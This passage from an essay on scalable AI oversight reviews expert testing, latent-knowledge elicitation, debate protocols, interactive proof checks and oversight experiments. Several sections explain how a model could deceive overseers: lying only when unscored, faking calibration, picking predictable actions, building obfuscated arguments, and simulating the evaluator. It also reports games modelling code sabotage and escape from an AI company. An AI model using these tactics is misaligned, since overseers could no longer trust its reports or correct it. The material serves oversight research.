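The second adviser knows more than the decision maker, but only about occasions when the decision maker chooses the safe option, so nobody sees what the risky option would have yielded. The ignorant adviser can therefore replace the missing knowledge with a random draw and produce an identical record. Babichenko uses this example to show that if the decision maker moves first and always chooses the best option, even tests that don't rely on average scores can't identify the better-informed adviser.

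With one safe and one risky option, the observer can succeed if the adviser speaks first. The observer ignores the periods in which the decision maker chooses the safe option and checks whether the adviser's recommendation was right in the others. A better-informed decision maker wins by choosing the risky option whenever she knows the adviser is wrong, even if that sometimes means taking a bad risk just to show that the adviser shouldn't have recommended it.

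A simpler remedy is to ask both parties to forecast the result of the chosen option. The better-informed party has the smaller average squared error in the long run, whoever moves first. An overseer could ask an AI model for such a forecast with every action. She would then again have a series of forecasts and outcomes, and could compare the model's forecasts with her own.

This tests the model only on the actions it takes. A model that chooses its own actions could pick ones whose results it can predict, pass the test, and then reject other options for reasons nobody can check. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to questions about what would happen if someone acted differently. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts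 told Alexander these systems were probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both results, which is rarely possible with real-world decisions.

### Truths that never arrive

Sometimes the overseer can grade an answer only by her own judgement. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a model to report what it knows about things its developers can't see, a problem they called "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee a solution.

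A causal influence diagram represents the model's situation as a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. The network includes the model's answer and its reward. A variable is latent if the developers can't observe it, so the reward can't depend on it directly. In one example, a model reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the temperature, so the model can make a good guess, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine to check the guess against.

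Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. If a football linesman is right 99 percent of the time, a referee who relies on him is honest even when the linesman is wrong. When a model is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answer is also the true one. This suggests that developers could produce an honest model by rewarding true answers wherever they can check them.

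The evaluator rewards answers that match her own best guess, so a model can earn reward by predicting what she will believe. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator and prove two theorems about it.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes its reward is an evaluation simulator.
2. If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

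Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or flawed, and a model learns to predict the label. If the engineer always misses a certain kind of flaw, the model predicts the labels more accurately by calling programs with that flaw correct. Random errors needn't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the true answer is still the best guess about the label.

In the second theorem, every label in training is right, so an honest model and a simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the flaws, while the simulator says the programs are correct.

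The second theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any model over another that does equally well in training. Real methods probably do favour some of these models, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they favour the honest ones. It also assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the further problem of questions that have no clear translation into the model's terms.

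The indifference assumption need not hold, because developers could use more than the model's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution.

An evaluation simulator copies the overseer, as a pretender can. It would fail Stewart's closeness condition because its answers never differ from the overseer's. But a score can reward differing answers only if outcomes show which of them were right. Without outcomes, an honest answer that differs from the overseer's looks to her like a mistake, so the score rewards agreement with her.

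### Informed models and honest models

The theory of expert testing covers only honest experts and pretenders. An AI model can also lack the relevant knowledge but report its beliefs honestly, or have the knowledge and misreport it.

An honest model that knows no more than the overseer fails Stewart's test. If it has nothing to add to the market price and so repeats it, its forecasts are too close to the overseer's to pass. The failure correctly shows that the model has no extra knowledge, but it is no evidence that the model is dishonest.

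An informed model can pass while lying to the overseer part of the time. In the example where a new hidden toss each period sets the chance of a one at 0.8 or 0.2, a model that sees the tosses gains 0.19 nats on average when it reports the true chance and loses 0.64 when it reports the opposite. If it lies in one period out of five, it still gains about 0.026 nats a period on average. Its forecasts are always 0.3 away from the overseer's, so it passes with probability 1.

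This model would fail a calibration check, because only 68 percent of the outcomes it forecast at 80 percent would happen. But it could pass by forecasting 68 percent instead of 80, and 32 instead of 20, while still reversing its answer at random one time in five. Its record would then look exactly like that of a less informed expert who honestly reports her beliefs, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can tell the two apart.

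The model can also tell the truth whenever someone scores it and lie the rest of the time without affecting its score. Friedl and colleagues make a related point about scoring rules, which give an expert a reason to report her beliefs when the report earns her something. Developers want a model that stays honest even when nothing depends on its answer.

An overseer can make selective lying harder by collecting the model's answers before choosing at random which ones to check. The model then can't predict whether she will catch a lie on a question she could check, but it may still identify the questions she could never check.

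A pass therefore supports only the claim that the model's forecasts beat the overseer's on this stream of outcomes. Even an honest model's advantage may not extend far beyond that stream. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

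An overseer who can't catch up with a model can test it well if she observes outcomes, because its lead over her keeps growing and she can see this in the record. If she doesn't observe outcomes, her inability to catch up makes testing harder. The more often her own judgement is wrong, the more questions there are on which an honest model and an evaluation simulator would answer differently, and she has no record she can use to determine which of the two she has.

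## Questioning and checking the model instead of waiting for outcomes

An overseer can sometimes check a claim directly, without waiting for an outcome. As in Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, she can multiply the factors a model gives her. This check works even if she could never learn to factor as well as the model. Several proposals for supervising AI models try to extend the idea to questions that are harder to check.

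### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

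Lean accepts a proof only if every step is explicit and follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Human readers can miss a gap. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson discussed an earlier proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, who retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one of its lemmas.

The overseer still has to check that the formal theorem matches what she wanted to know, but that usually takes far less reading than the proof. For one research-level result, the authors published a short file containing the statement for people to read first, according to Vozpopuli. They also used a program called Comparator to confirm that the theorem matched a specification people had reviewed and that the proof relied only on Lean's standard axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for hard problems uses the same program to verify solutions automatically.

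A certificate of this kind applies only to the claim, so the overseer can't infer from it that the model is honest elsewhere. It would be equally valid if the model had been trying to deceive her. A model could produce a thousand correct proofs and still lie about whether its code is safe. Also, an honest expert who rightly believes a conjecture but has no proof can't get a certificate.

### Debate as a proof system

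Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each can gain by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose a model states the sum of a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The model splits the list in half and gives a total for each half, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to the stated sum. If the sum is wrong, at least one of the totals must be wrong too, and the opposing model picks that half. The first model then splits that half, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it against the list. With 20 additions and one lookup, she can catch an error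 anywhere in the list. If the original sum is right, the first model can win by answering truthfully, whatever its opponent picks.

The judge must be able to confirm that the parts, if true, would establish the whole claim, and to settle the last question herself. The opponent must be able to find the faulty part.

The last question can take a lot of work to settle if it is a matter of judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) starts from the principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a protocol from this line of work in which some steps call for a human opinion, and asking again may produce a different answer. One model works through the computation and states, at each step, the probability that the next bit is a 1. The other model may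 stop at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then estimates that probability by collecting repeated opinions on that step alone.

The precision she needs depends on a number K, which measures how strongly errors in the individual judgements affect the final answer. With K = 1, shifting every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, she must estimate the disputed probability to within 1/600 under the protocol, which takes about 20 million samples. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version might need far fewer samples.

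Holland and colleagues also show that a model can argue accurately enough to win and still influence what else the judge learns by choosing which acceptable statements to make.

### When nobody can find the error

In the debate about the sum, the opposing model can find the wrong half by adding up the numbers. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard for the opponent to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

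For example, suppose a dishonest model claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so the opponent knows the claim is false. The dishonest model divides the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The opponent has to pick the half that does contain one, which is then divided the same way, and so on. After about 1,000 rounds one candidate is left, and the judge checks whether it divides the number. To win, the opponent must pick correctly every time, which amounts to factoring the number.

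In this case the opponent could show the judge the fast test instead. Other subjects may have no such shortcut. A physicist who has seen many similar problems may recognize that an answer is wrong but be unable to say which step of a long derivation fails. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because a sound one may look the same to her.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters can't write everything out in steps that a person can judge. A computation that is short when another AI model judges it may be too long for any model to write out in steps small enough for a person. If each step expands into 100 simpler ones, five levels of expansion turn one step into ten billion. The debaters can explore only a narrow path through these steps, so they need to know which ones to examine.

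### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the error. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

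Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being right and still reject the conclusion, and the prover can't reliably pick a step where the estimate is far off. If the prover can identify the error, it can win a large correction only by revealing the flaw in its own argument.

A dishonest estimator could use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are right and the conclusion depends on every one. If the estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion appears to have only a 37 percent chance of being true. Yet the prover can't show that any single estimate is off by more than one percentage point.

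The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on an assumption called stability. Roughly, the honest prover must be able to find an argument whose conclusion stays about as likely when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, a conclusion might hold as long as at least 90 of 100 independent pieces of evidence are sound. If each piece is 99 percent likely to be sound, the conclusion is more than 99.99 percent likely to hold, and small errors in the estimates barely change that. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one uses.

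Long chains of deduction, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion, don't meet the assumption. If someone can formalize the chain, Lean can check it. The protocol offers no guarantee for a long chain that nobody can formalize and has no more robust alternative.

### Checking a single model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a protocol for consulting one model at a time, as people usually do. The overseer questions the model about one fixed claim and accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers.

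Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the overseer carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake. The probability that it passes is then

1 − c(1 − q).

The overseer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by this number each time a check passes. She accepts the claim when the value reaches 20 and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time. If the claim is false, the expected evidence value never rises, so the value reaches 20 with probability at most 5 percent, whatever strategy the model uses. This follows from the same kind of martingale argument that limits a pretender's score.

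Zhang and colleagues work this out for a claim that a 20 × 20 matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The overseer picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. An overseer who never makes a mistake would accept a wrong product after five checks with probability at most 1/32, or 3.1 percent. If she does each check correctly about 99 percent of the time, the limit is 3.3 percent after five checks and 6.5 percent after four, so she needs five.

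Each round also adds a chance that a correct claim will fail the check, because the model may answer badly or the overseer may make a mistake. If the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time, a correct product passes five rounds with probability at least 91 percent. A sixth round would bring that lower bound below 90 percent.

The five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 to multiply the matrices directly. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the five checks take about 30 million operations, while direct multiplication takes about 2 billion.

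Other claims offer no such shortcut. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two sessions at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 percent chance of picking it. An overseer who checks correctly 90 percent of the time would need 332 passed checks to reach an evidence value of 20. The protocol then guarantees only a near-zero chance that a correct schedule passes them all. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be better.

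c is harder to justify than q. Algebra gives q for the matrix check, but c has to hold even if the model words accurate answers in a way that confuses the overseer. Zhang and colleagues assume values for c and have not tested the protocol on people. They also say the protocol doesn't solve the latent-knowledge problem. Like a Lean certificate, the 5 percent limit applies to one claim and holds whether or not the model is honest.

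### How well oversight works in experiments

Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time at a 400-point gap. The estimate comes from games between weaker "Guards" and stronger "Houdinis". They played many models against each other in both roles and measured how skill in each role rose with general ability. In debate, better judges won more often, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading judges. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, the attackers' skill rose faster than the defenders'.

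With the same gap, the success rate was 10.0 percent for hidden flaws, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company. These figures already assume the best number of oversight steps, with each supervised model then overseeing a stronger one. Every step has to work, so if three steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51 percent of the time. The rates fall further when the overseen system is even stronger.

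The debate result may have a simpler explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally hard as the judges improved. The stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating a debate.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that the same thing affected Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of question, and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions. If she answers those herself and accepts the model's answers on the rest, she will be right 80 percent of the time without evaluating any of the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model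 were less likely to answer correctly.

They then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right on three. Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent afterwards, still below the 75 percent participants would have reached by accepting the model's initial answers. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

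In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they noticed contradictions in the model's answers, pieced together useful information from them, or both. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer. A skilled deceiver would be less likely to help the overseer in either way.

Participants had more time in the second study. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, 75 percent of which were right. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned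 an extra 15 dollars for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group was too small to show that people do better without the model, but GPT-4's answers gave people in the main study no visible advantage.

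### Cooperation between the advisers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with a discussion in which two strong models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. A weaker model then reads the discussion and answers the question. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions where the two models initially disagreed and exactly one was right.

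| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did much better than the judge alone, but on average no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers. The coin toss would have been right half the time, because one of the two models was always right at the start. Disagreement resolution did better than debate but slightly worse than the stronger adviser alone. To rely on the stronger adviser, the judge would need to know which one it was.

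The judge also contributed little to the improvement. The advisers agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions in each set, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and acknowledge that a dishonest one would undermine both methods. The result therefore shows how capable, cooperative models can correct each other, but doesn't show that a weak judge can catch a deceptive one.

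### Whether oversight adds least when the judge already knows

Stewart's test works poorly when the overseer would soon have learned the truth herself. An analogous finding here would be that oversight helps least when the judge could already answer alone, but none of these experiments shows this directly.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing how the benefit of oversight depends on the judge's ability. With one pair of advisers, their method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points when the judge was weakest, and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger judges. But this compares two kinds of oversight, and the gain over no oversight might follow a different pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the judge's own knowledge explains some earlier successes, which is a different claim. A direct test would give judges of varying ability the same questions and advisers, and compare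 each judge's accuracy with and without help.

A judge can also know too little to benefit from questioning. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the formal checks of their protocol, and recorded how often Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 198 graduate-level science questions | 14.9% | 66.9% |
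| 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test | 32.1% | 25.0% |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right, but on the harder test Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. A stronger pair did reasonably well on the harder test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 73.5 percent of right answers and 36.9 percent of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and so challenged only the parts it understood.

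They also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1 percent of them, and 9.1 percent when they told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. Haiku might accept more wrong answers from a model with a better strategy.

### Tasks with no crisp check

All these methods eventually reach something the overseer can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that this never happens in important parts of AI safety research. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy otherwise. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The objection concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

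For example, researchers might train a small model to misbehave and then study how to detect it. Someone must then judge how much evidence the results provide about whether a much larger model is secretly pursuing its own goals. No calculation settles this, and experts may disagree.

If developers train a model on human approval of such judgements, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments correct such errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "ether", until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But if developers release a dangerous model because they wrongly believe it is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

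One reply is to break the task into parts. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is the case. The debate about a sum ends with the question of what number appears in a list, but a debate about safety may end with the question of how relevant an experiment is, which could be as hard to judge as the original question.

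The overseer also has to combine the parts, and the shared blind spots described earlier make this harder. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead her is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten when they share a doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't handle shared errors well. Such errors also affect the stability assumption behind prover–estimator debate, because needing only 90 of 100 pieces of evidence doesn't protect an argument if one mistake can invalidate them all.

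The other reply is to train models on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But to measure whether the skill has carried over, the overseer would have to judge the new tests, which she can't do reliably. Researchers might learn to predict when skills carry over, but Bowkis and colleagues regard this as unsolved.

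They propose studying both replies on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and on research completed after the model's training data ended. In both cases the researchers have answers to compare with the model's, so they can measure how often a method misleads an overseer who doesn't have those answers. An overseer who uses the method on a question that nobody can grade must still assume that it works as well there.
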